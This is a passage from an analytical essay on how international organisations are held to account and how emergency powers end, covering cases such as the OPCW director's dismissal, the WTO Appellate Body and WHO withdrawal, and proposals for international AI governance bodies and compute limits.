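| Mechanism | Who judges | Typical penalty |
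|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | An official's superiors | A damaged career |
| Supervisory | Member states, often through a board | Narrower powers, or a new head |
| Fiscal | Whoever provides the money | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from limits on authority to a criminal sentence |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer loans or lost sales |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Less cooperation |
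| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige |

Supervisory and fiscal mechanisms are strong in international organisations, but they make these organisations answer mainly to powerful states. Grant and Keohane say that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonise the US government have to resign, citing Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist, as an example. This is appropriate if a body should answer to those who gave it its powers. If it should instead answer to the people its decisions affect, a farmer who loses his land to a dam has a stronger claim to hold it to account than the US Treasury does, but far less power to do so.

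Withdrawal is not among the seven, though a member that leaves usually takes its money with it.

### Appointments

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, in May 1997. Three years later its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term ending in May 2005, but he served less than a year of that term.

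The United States, the largest contributor to the OPCW's budget, accused Bustani of bad management. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US government was making its case for war. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call on him to resign. *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many organisations, records 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it fell short of the 28 votes the Council usually requires.

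The United States then called for a special session of the conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him. Abstentions had saved him in the Council a month earlier, but the conference ignores them when it counts a two-thirds majority, so the motion passed with 87 per cent of the 55 votes counted.

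Bustani challenged his dismissal before the tribunal. The OPCW argued that the judges had no power to review his removal because it was a political decision, and that its head was not a staff member. Bustani replied that the treaty allowed the conference to appoint a Director-General but not to dismiss one, and that "lack of confidence" was too vague a charge to answer. In July 2003 the judges set the dismissal aside and awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury. By then his successor had been in office for about a year. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, discusses whether the ruling departs from earlier law by letting judges review the acts of an organisation's political organs.

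The judgment makes it more expensive to dismiss a director before the end of a term, but a few years' salary will not deter a large state. Members still need some way to remove a bad director. According to Bustani, the OPCW's rules had no provision for a no-confidence motion, so his opponents could improvise the procedure.

#### The WTO's missing judges

Bustani's opponents needed 48 votes, but at the WTO a single government could block appointments to the Appellate Body, because members appoint its seven judges by consensus. Judges serve four-year terms, renewable once, and each appeal needs three of them. The United States blocked one judge's renewal in 2016 under President Obama, and every appointment from 2017 under President Trump. Two more terms ended in December 2019, leaving one judge and making the Appellate Body unable to hear new appeals.

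The US government complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own past rulings as binding precedent and imposed duties that members had never accepted. Some other governments agreed with parts of this. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles that addressed much of the US complaint, including a firm deadline and a statement that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected the principles. Until then, its block had worked as a check because it led other members to offer real limits on the judges. After that, the block mostly freed governments, including the American one, from rulings they disliked.

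A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body without judges, and the ruling against it then has no legal force. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same the following month, after losing over its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others created a substitute under a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, they agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. More than 50 WTO members have joined, including the EU's 27 states. The arbitrators decided their first appeal in December 2022, over Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe. The arrangement avoids the American veto because only participants choose the arbitrators. But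 the arbitrators have heard very few appeals, and the arrangement cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

The United States used the same veto to block the appointment of a WTO Director-General. According to Third World Network, it dropped its opposition to Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala only after Joe Biden's election in November 2020. The post was vacant for six months.

### Money

Each year the European Parliament votes on whether to approve how the Commission spent the EU's budget. In December 1998 it refused to approve the accounts for 1996, after Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, had given members of the Parliament evidence of fraud and favouritism. The refusal had no automatic consequences, and a motion to dismiss the Commission failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232. But the Commission, led by Jacques Santer, had to accept an inquiry by independent experts. They reported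 on 15 March that it was becoming difficult to find anyone with even the slightest sense of responsibility, and the whole Commission resigned that night.

This check worked without cutting off any money. The vote mattered because it led to an inquiry whose findings made the Commission's position hopeless. The check also required a majority in a parliament with members from 15 countries, so no single government could have used it to remove a Commission it disliked.

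#### Withholding UN dues

Any government can withhold its UN dues without anyone's approval. The General Assembly sets each member's share, which for 2025 to 2027 is 22 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China. A member that owes two full years' dues is supposed to lose its vote in the Assembly.

The Assembly tried to use that penalty against a great power in the 1960s and gave up. The Soviet Union and France had refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed, although the International Court of Justice advised that the missions' costs counted as UN expenses. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote. The Assembly held almost an entire session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether to enforce the penalty. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on it and announced that it too might withhold money one day.

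Congress has since used unpaid contributions to obtain two quite different changes at the UN. In April 1994 it withheld part of the American contribution until the UN set up an independent office to inspect its own spending. The Assembly created the office that July, and every member gained from better inspection. The United States was the largest debtor, and in 1999 Congress offered $926 million towards the country's arrears on several conditions, one of which was a cut in the American share of the budget from 25 to 22 per cent. The Assembly agreed to the cut in December 2000, and other members took over the cost. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered $34 million to cover the gap in the first year.

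The threat to stop paying works because large shares are hard to replace. If a member that pays 22 per cent of the budget stops, the others must pay 28 per cent more (22/78) to keep the budget whole. If the largest share were 10 per cent, they would have to pay only 11 per cent more. Olof Palme, Sweden's prime minister, proposed a lower ceiling in 1985 so that the UN would depend less on any one payer. The Assembly has lowered the ceiling only once since, in the deal with Congress. At the end of 2025 members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, and the United States owed most of it.

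### Withdrawal

The right to withdraw protects states that are outvoted, but it also lets a state escape rules meant to restrain it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA needed access to North Korea's reactors more than it needed the country's dues.

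When a rich member leaves, the loss of money can change policy. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984, and UNESCO lost a quarter of its budget. Britain left a year later. Both objected to waste, and to plans for a new world information order that they thought would encourage censorship. In 1987 UNESCO's members replaced its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, and his successor abandoned the plans. Other governments had also tired of M'Bow, so the departures were probably only part of the reason. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

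The same threat failed in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine. American law then required the US government to stop paying, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its income, but its members did not reverse the decision. The United States left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and planned to shed more than a fifth of its staff. In May 2025 the other members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent. At the same meeting they adopted a pandemic agreement that the United States had stopped negotiating, and China promised $500 million over five years. The withdrawal left the WHO with less money, but it also reduced American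 influence over the organisation's policy and increased China's.

In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 31 of them part of the UN, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Some UN offices have no membership of their own, so leaving them means the United States stops participating in and funding them. The panel can still assess the evidence without the US government, but losing a very large emitter does more damage to a treaty that limits emissions.

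### Does tighter control make organisations work better?

Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, argues that governments are a greater danger to international institutions than wayward officials are. Members set up an institution for a common purpose, and then one of them tries to use it for its own. Governments often defend pressure on an institution as a way to keep its officials in line.

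Lall measured performance using reviews published between 2008 and 2018 by Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and a network of 18 donor countries. The reviewers rated 54 institutions on their results and their management of money, strategy and knowledge. He combined each reviewer's ratings into a single score.

To measure independence, he surveyed senior officials at all 54 institutions. He asked whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda, and whether that body decides by voting or requires unanimity. He combined the answers with the share of funding from sources other than governments to form an index. He then used the institutions' written rules to build a second index with the same components.

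The two indices were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In almost half of the institutions, for example, the governing body could take majority votes on paper but worked by consensus in practice. Only independence in practice was associated with good performance. A rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in independence in practice was associated with a move from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile, compared with the 52nd for the same rise in independence on paper.

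Three UN food agencies, all based in Rome and with nearly the same members, illustrate the gap:

| | Food and Agriculture Organization | World Food Programme | International Fund for Agricultural Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence on paper (0 to 6) | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Independence in practice (0 to 6) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Performance (0 is about average) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In Lall's account, powerful governments, especially the United States, repeatedly frustrated the plans of the Food and Agriculture Organization's staff. The other two agencies were better protected because they worked closely with campaign groups and other partners who had a stake in their success, and because governments found their field work harder to watch. Governments can more easily watch institutions that monitor whether states keep their promises, and these institutions tended to have less independence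 in practice. An AI inspectorate would probably start with the same disadvantage.

Good performance may also earn an institution more independence. Lall tested this with models that let performance and independence affect each other, and found that the effect of independence on performance was stronger and more consistent. Donor governments rated the institutions in his study, but he points out that biased donors would presumably favour institutions they control, which would hide the effect he found. A more serious limit is that the sample consists largely of development and humanitarian agencies and includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW. The finding may not apply to bodies that need the freedom to accuse a government of cheating, which differs from the freedom to run a vaccination programme. An institution that performs well can also treat people unjustly.

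In a comment published by the University of Oxford, Lall said that we can ensure effectiveness "only" by preventing capture. His results support a weaker claim, since independence and the other factors in his main model together explain about a third of the variation in performance.

Still, the study counts against tight control by individual governments. Writing independence into the treaty will not be enough, because a strong state can ignore the text. Lall suggests that governments treat these institutions more like central banks and band together when one of them tries to take over. He still wants officials to be watched. Independent institutions in his data were also more likely to open their records and accept outside evaluation and complaints. With two colleagues, he examined more than 20,000 development projects and found that rules on access to information were associated with better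 results only where people could appeal a refusal to someone independent.

His advice that officials should find more money outside governments is harder to accept, because an organisation with its own income can resist not only a bullying member but also a majority with good reason to reject its accounts.

### How many members it takes

For any means of control, drafters can ask how many members must agree to use it and whether the strongest member can use it alone.

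| Lever | Who must agree | Can the strongest pull it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the OPCW's head | Two-thirds of members voting for or against | No |
| Blocking a WTO appeals judge | One member | Yes |
| Refusing to approve the EU's accounts | A majority in the European Parliament | No |
| Withholding UN dues | One member | Yes, with the most effect |
| Leaving the WHO | One member | Yes, with the most effect |

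A "no" in the last column gives only partial protection, because a strong state can still collect votes and persuade others to abstain. If the OPCW had required a majority of all its members, about 145 at the time, Bustani's opponents would have needed 73 votes, 25 more than they got.

A treaty can limit the damage a state can do by acting alone. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, so that a government could not close the court by blocking appointments. A ceiling on each member's share of the budget would weaken the threat not to pay. A long notice period, with dues owed until the end, would give the other members time to adjust while still letting a small state leave if it needed to. The body would still have to collect those dues. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress made it a condition that the country give a year's notice and pay what it owed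 before leaving. The United States gave the notice and left in 2026, but it still owed about $260 million.

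## Emergency powers and the rules that end them

Governments are least likely to withhold money from an international body or block its appointments when they are frightened. In a crisis they want somebody to act, and they may accept orders they would have refused a month earlier.

The holder of an emergency power claims that there is an exceptional threat, does something the normal rules don't allow, and promises that this is temporary. Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, call such breaks with the rules "supposedly temporary" because many outlast the crisis. A fast or forceful power is not an emergency power if the normal rules allow it. For example, inspectors can demand entry to a suspected chemical weapons plant within days, but every member agreed to that when it joined the treaty.

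About 90 per cent of constitutions include rules for a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. International organisations have hardly any such rules, so their officials improvise. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, explains that when states founded these bodies, almost nobody expected them to become powerful enough to need emergency rules. A body's mandate normally grows over years, but in a crisis it can openly gain a great deal of authority in weeks, with at least the tacit consent of its strongest members.

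### Why some emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen's book *Emergency powers of international organizations* (2019) traces what became of six such powers. Some states or officials gain from an emergency power and want to keep it, while those it burdens want to end or limit it. In his theory, the side with the more believable arguments wins. The two sides argue about proportionality: whether the threat still makes the measure necessary, whether the measure works, and what burdens it imposes, above all on individual rights.

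If people still feel threatened, can see results and lose few rights, an international body's emergency power becomes normal, which is called a ratchet. If the threat has faded, or the measure violates rights that nearly everyone accepts, the body has to scale it back, which is called a rollback.

| Body | Emergency power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | General laws for every state, from 2001 | The Council used the power again |
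| UN Security Council | Sanctions on terrorism suspects without a hearing | The Council added an independent reviewer |
| WHO | Travel warnings during SARS, 2003 | States wrote emergency powers into the health regulations |
| WHO | Its handling of swine flu, 2009 | The WHO accepted stricter procedures |
| European Union | Loans to euro states on strict conditions, from 2010 | States made the lending fund permanent |
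| European Union | The European Central Bank's support for government debt | The bank kept the role |

At both the Security Council and the WHO, one emergency power lasted and the other lost ground, so the type of organisation cannot explain the difference. The wishes of the strongest states don't easily explain the two Security Council cases either, because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, according to Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of the book in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations).

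### Laws for every state

The Security Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, by ordering sanctions on one country or sending troops to another. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and tighten border controls. The resolution named no country and had no end date. It was at most implicitly temporary, because the Council's special powers exist to deal with threats to peace, which eventually pass.

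A 1999 convention contained some of these duties, but only four states had ratified it by then. The Council made the duties compulsory for all 189 UN members. Several international lawyers concluded that it had exceeded its powers under the UN Charter, but the permanent members disagreed. The Council held no public debate before the vote. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" asked Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador, whom Kreuder-Sonnen quotes.

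The resolution burdened some countries far more than others. The United States had largely drafted it from its own counter-terrorism law and had nothing to change. Governments in some smaller developing countries used the new rules against their domestic opponents.

In April 2004 the Council legislated again with Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. This time other governments could object in open debate. Brazil, India and Pakistan were among those that said the Charter did not let the Council legislate, and that one body should not both write rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that such weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind. The resolution passed unanimously, with Brazil and Pakistan, then members of the Council, voting for it. In 2014 the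 Council legislated once more, on people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups, and drew little criticism outside universities.

Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that terrorism still seemed a grave threat and that the resolutions limited the sovereignty of states, which arouses less sympathy than the rights of a person whose bank account is frozen. Heupel and colleagues add that the committee overseeing resolution 1540 put states that needed help in touch with established organisations, asked for reports much like those states already write for human rights bodies, and invited academics to join its reviews. The Council also did not punish governments that failed to report for years, so they had little reason to fight the resolution.

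The European courts may also explain the difference between the two Council cases. People on the sanctions list could sue there, whereas governments that disliked resolution 1540 had no court to go to. Kreuder-Sonnen could reply that the judges ruled as they did because the right to a hearing is so widely accepted, but the same argument might have achieved much less without them.

### SARS and swine flu

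In November 2002 people in southern China began to catch a new form of pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). It infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Under health regulations from 1969, the WHO's staff could publish information about an outbreak only if the affected state approved.

In April 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General, had the WHO advise travellers to put off non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong. The WHO later extended the warnings to a total of ten areas, including places in Canada and Taiwan, and publicly criticised China's handling of the SARS outbreak. The regulations did not give the WHO this power, and its assembly of members had not voted on it. China objected fiercely. Canada protested about the warning for Toronto, and the WHO withdrew it within a week.

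Kreuder-Sonnen found no sign that any government had directed the WHO's staff. But the warnings did no harm to most of the powerful states, and the outbreak was over by July. Talks on new health regulations had dragged on for years, and now the WHO could point to a success. In May 2005 its members adopted revised regulations, under which the Director-General can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures even if the affected state disagrees. A committee of experts advises on the decision but cannot block it. In 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although nine of the 15 experts were against it.

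Vabulas (2020), reviewing *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, asks whether a ratchet like this is simply a reform. If the old rules were bad and states replaced them after seeing something better, the result is hard to call an abuse. Reform seems the fairer description of the SARS case. Brundtland acted without permission, but her successors have it under regulations that set limits she didn't have. For example, the Director-General's emergency recommendations expire after three months unless he or she extends them.

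The WHO's next big emergency had the opposite outcome. In June 2009 it declared swine flu a pandemic, which triggered governments' existing contracts to buy vaccines from drug companies. The disease turned out to be fairly mild. Critics accused the WHO of being too close to the companies and of secrecy, because it had not named its expert advisers. The WHO then accepted new procedures and rules on conflicts of interest. This fits the theory well, because the WHO struggled to justify its actions once people no longer believed in the threat.

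Five years later the WHO had the opposite problem. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August. More than 11,000 people died in the epidemic. Vabulas notes that Kreuder-Sonnen himself ends his book by saying that the growing problem is too little international authority, not too much. Rules that restrain emergency powers therefore have to leave officials willing to use them.

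### Lending in the euro crisis

In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at interest rates it could afford, and Ireland and Portugal were soon in similar trouble. The EU treaties did not provide for a rescue fund and barred the European Central Bank from lending to governments. That June the euro states set up a fund outside the EU's own institutions, which could start new loan programmes for only three years. Within those three years they created a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and agreed to amend the EU treaties to allow for it. The first fund stopped starting new programmes on schedule, but the permanent fund kept the power to lend on strict conditions.

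Borrowers had to accept terms from the Troika, made up of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The terms included reforms to health care, education and labour law, and cuts to minimum wages. In 2015 Greece promised to agree relevant laws with its lenders before passing them, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a veto. The promise was part of Greece's loan programme, which ended in August 2018, though Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in 2019 that the Troika still held the veto. The fund is permanent, but its power over a country lasts only while that country needs money, apart from some monitoring afterwards.

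The European Central Bank took on a new role too. In 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the bank announced a plan to buy the bonds of governments that accepted conditions. The announcement calmed investors, so the bank never had to buy any bonds under that plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic it started a new emergency purchase programme, which *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2023) describes as the latest strengthening of this role.

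The lending is an awkward case for his theory. Cuts to wages and health care affect individuals directly, so opponents should have had strong arguments, yet the system survived. His 2019 article attributes this mainly to the power of the lending states and to judges unwilling to stop a rescue during a crisis. In the euro crisis, the lenders' money seems to have mattered more than the strength of their opponents' arguments. Vabulas suspects that emergency powers may be one more way for powerful states to control international bodies.

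### End dates

Emergency powers last partly because someone has to decide to end them. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease them, but Britain and the United States could veto any resolution that did so, and most of the sanctions stayed until 2003.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless members renew it. Kouroutakis and Ranchordás (2016), in *Snoozing Democracy*, call it conventional wisdom that these clauses keep crisis measures from becoming permanent. The method sometimes works. In May 2000 the Security Council imposed a 12-month ban on arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the ban lapsed the following May without anyone having to repeal it.

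Drafters can also put the expiry date on the wrong part of a measure. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gave its oversight committee two years, but set no end date for the duty it placed on states to pass laws. The Council has renewed the committee several times, most recently until November 2032. If it had let the committee lapse, states would still have had that duty, with no committee to oversee it.

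It also matters who decides on renewal. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a signature. Presidents have kept some emergencies going for decades. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this for more than 40 years, according to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*. The WHO's three-month limit has a similar weakness, since the Director-General both issues and extends the recommendations. Repeated extensions kept the polio recommendations, first issued in 2014, in place for more than a decade.

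Letting a parliament decide whether to renew an emergency doesn't by itself ensure that the emergency ends, because the majority that wanted it one year usually still wants it the next. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament must now renew the emergency regularly, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* finds that renewal has become routine.

### Review by another organ

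A court or an outside panel can examine an emergency measure on its merits, but a reviewer who has to rule during a crisis may fear making it worse. In 2012 Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the euro states' permanent fund. The EU's Court of Justice upheld it that November, during the crisis. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the judges gave way to political pressure, but nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether they did or simply thought the fund lawful.

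Reviewers find it easier to be frank after an emergency is over. In 2011 an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported on the swine flu response. It found no evidence of wrongdoing by the WHO but criticised the decision to keep the experts' names secret. A late report can do little for people the measure has already harmed, so a sensible compromise is for the reviewer to report shortly before each renewal vote. Members would then have information besides the account of the officials who hold the power.

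Kreuder-Sonnen would like the EU to adopt an "emergency constitution" in advance that states who may declare an emergency, who then governs and within what limits. He admits that this would probably require rebuilding much of the EU's constitutional order. Markus Patberg, a political theorist who writes with Heupel and colleagues, doubts that it would work. He expects judges to defer to the executive anyway, and thinks such rules suit a curfew better than a crisis in which governments build new institutions. The second point is strong, because an institution such as a fund has staff and loans that run for decades, which make it harder to end than a curfew.

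*Constitutionalizing the EU in an age of emergencies* (2022) proposes making the EU's executive permanently simpler and more democratic, so that it already answers to a critical public when a crisis comes.

### Rising majorities

In a 2004 proposal for how the United States should respond to terrorist attacks, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman suggested making emergencies harder to renew the longer they last. A simple majority of the legislature could approve an emergency for about two months. The first renewal would need 60 per cent, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60 per cent after that.

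Suppose an international council of 20 members halts all experiments that make viruses more infectious. The voting rule counts all 20 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

| Vote | Votes needed | Members who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Start the halt | 11 | 10 |
| First renewal (60%) | 12 | 9 |
| Second renewal (70%) | 14 | 7 |
| Later renewals (80%) | 16 | 5 |

A halt with exactly 11 steady supporters lasts two months. With 12 or 13 it lasts four months, and with 14 or 15 it lasts six. Only a halt with at least 16 supporters can continue indefinitely. A narrow majority can therefore impose a halt at once, but it has to win over critics to make the halt last longer.

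How votes are counted matters here as much as it did when the chemical weapons organisation dismissed its director. If the council counted only votes for and against, 15 supporters facing five opponents would have 75 per cent and would lose a later renewal vote. If two of the five abstained, the same 15 would have 83 per cent and would win.

#### If the danger does not go away

Experiments on viruses will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, but the halt on them may not last that long. Once it reaches the 80 per cent stage, each renewal needs votes from at least 16 of the 20 members. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting any given renewal, the chance of getting those votes is about 96 per cent. With six renewals a year, the halt then has only a 77 per cent chance of lasting a year without a break, and about a 7 per cent chance of lasting ten years.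 Real governments change their positions less often than this assumes, but a few elections could still end the halt.

The main objection is that a determined minority could end a measure that the world needs. Five members could do it because they were persuaded that the danger had passed, because they hosted the laboratories, or because they wanted a favour in return for their votes. In the last two cases, the number of opponents is not evidence that the danger has passed.

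One reply is that states should meet a lasting danger with a lasting rule, adopted by the normal procedure, and that the emergency measure only has to hold until then. But negotiating such a rule takes time. Nearly two years passed between the end of the SARS outbreak and the new health regulations, and the euro states needed more than two years to replace their temporary fund. Under Ackerman's timetable, the 80 per cent rule applies after six months. An international council could use periods of eight months instead, so that the 80 per cent rule would apply only after two years, but a bare majority could then impose an unjustified halt for eight months. Even with the longer periods, a permanent treaty might never bind the states that host the laboratories, since they could refuse to join.

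The council could also stop raising the threshold at 70 per cent, so that ending the halt would take seven votes against renewal instead of five. Or it could bar members with a direct stake from voting, as the chemical weapons treaty does when its council considers cancelling an inspection. If two members were barred, a later renewal would need 15 of the remaining 18 votes. Four opponents would then be enough to end the halt, but none of them would have a laboratory of their own to protect.

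A majority could get round the scheme by letting the halt lapse and declaring a new emergency the next day with 11 votes. The treaty would have to forbid this unless there was new evidence, and let someone outside the council decide whether the evidence was new.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, make a more basic objection to Ackerman's attempt to keep emergencies separate from ordinary law, so that what officials do in one would not count as a precedent later. They doubt that people can forget a precedent so completely. They also object that he left it unclear which powers an emergency would confer, though a treaty could list them. The Security Council's record supports their view of precedent, since resolution 1373 made resolution 1540 easier to pass and probably would have done so even if it had expired before then. Requiring larger majorities for successive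 renewals cannot erase a precedent either, but a council that relied on one to start a new halt would still need 16 votes to extend it six months later.

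## How the proposed AI bodies divide and check power

Most proposals for AI bodies give much more space to what the body should do than to who could stop it. Few contain a check as exact as Ackerman's rising majorities. The five proposed bodies compared below range from one that would only check national regulators to one that would own the world's only advanced AI.

### Checking the regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee firms. Each government would license developers, large data centres and any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs). The organisation would judge whether each government's rules and ability to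 enforce them met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

This is close to a confederation, because the common body judges governments and only governments give orders to firms. The arrangement also protects secrets, since a country with leading AI developers will not want a rival's nationals inside those developers' offices. Trager and colleagues note that some states probably used the IAEA to learn nuclear technology. A small country without expert regulators could ask the common body to monitor its firms, but would still impose any penalties itself.

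A stronger version would require each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishment would then be automatic unless governments acted together to stop it, which solves the usual problem that no government wants to impose sanctions first. But a mistake by the certifiers could shut a country out of most of the world's AI markets without any government having voted for it, and the governance plan includes no appeal. Countries with large markets have less to fear, because Trager and colleagues expect that if a key state left, others might drop the compulsory restrictions too, and the arrangement might not survive. The certifiers would know this when judging the United States or China.

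Who would vote remains open. The board should include states with advanced AI, states without it, technical experts and civil society. To keep powerful states interested, the board could weight votes by economic size, give those states permanent seats, or decide by consensus, which tends to favour powerful states in practice.

#### The nuclear model

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules and eventually pilot inspections of data centres. Under a companion agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this embargo could be tighter than the nuclear one, because each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He adds that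 the plan would be much less effective if developers stopped needing huge numbers of chips.

His model, the IAEA, gives technically advanced states a privileged place without making it permanent. The outgoing Board of Governors fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats. It gives ten to the states it judges most advanced in nuclear technology and three to leading states in regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. The Board takes most decisions by majority, and it appoints the Director General for four years with the Conference's approval. Breaches go to the Board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran's.

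Trager and colleagues like the idea of allocating seats by technological advancement, because new AI powers could gain seats over time. But the outgoing Board has to decide which states count as advanced, and that judgement would be more political in AI than in nuclear power, where people can count reactors.

A larger difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is whom they would inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the promises of states without nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons and want to stop others from getting them, so they have often supported inspections. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, and their interests in AI differ.

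The IAEA also separates membership from inspection, an arrangement that drafters of an AI body could copy. A state may leave the agency by giving written notice, as North Korea did in 1994. But inspections are governed by separate agreements with each state, which last as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea therefore still had a legal duty to accept inspectors after it left.

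### Halting the most advanced research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, and has drafted a treaty to stop it from being built prematurely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, with smaller ones exempt.

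To enforce this, states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The upper threshold is 100 times higher, so the same chips would take nearly two years to reach it. An unmonitored group could break the ban only by training for that long or by secretly linking several clusters.

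Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. The Council would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the appointee. A technical body under the Director-General would run the inspections, but either Council member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries would join the agreement but have no vote, though the Council could invite them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the Council, but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

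Mill's warning about unions with two dominant members applies here, and the Council cannot act when the two disagree. A company in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at its site, and either could refuse. The company would also have to show them its training code and data, and give the technical body copies of the model if asked. The technical body could therefore collect a large number of models, though it would not build any AI itself.

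#### Watching people instead of machines

Because algorithms improve, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so an authority that controlled only computers would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible. They would instead ban research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train it.

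Restricting research keeps the number of monitored machines from growing, but it requires monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and perhaps 70,000 people attend the main conferences. A ban on publishing some results would affect them even if they never used a large computer.

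The Director-General could immediately tighten the computing limits or widen the definition of forbidden research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it, which is a good default because keeping the restriction requires agreement. An order to pause a particular training run would instead last until the technical body considered the run safe, unless the United States or China vetoed it. A single company would therefore have less protection from a lasting mistake than researchers in general.

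### Building AI together

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes letting one international laboratory develop advanced AI and banning everyone else from doing so. Member governments would make cloud-computing companies block training runs outside MAGIC above about 10²⁴ FLOP, while MAGIC's researchers looked for safer ways to build AI. The benefits, such as new medicines, would go to all members. Miotti later argued for the prohibition that states would largely enforce themselves.

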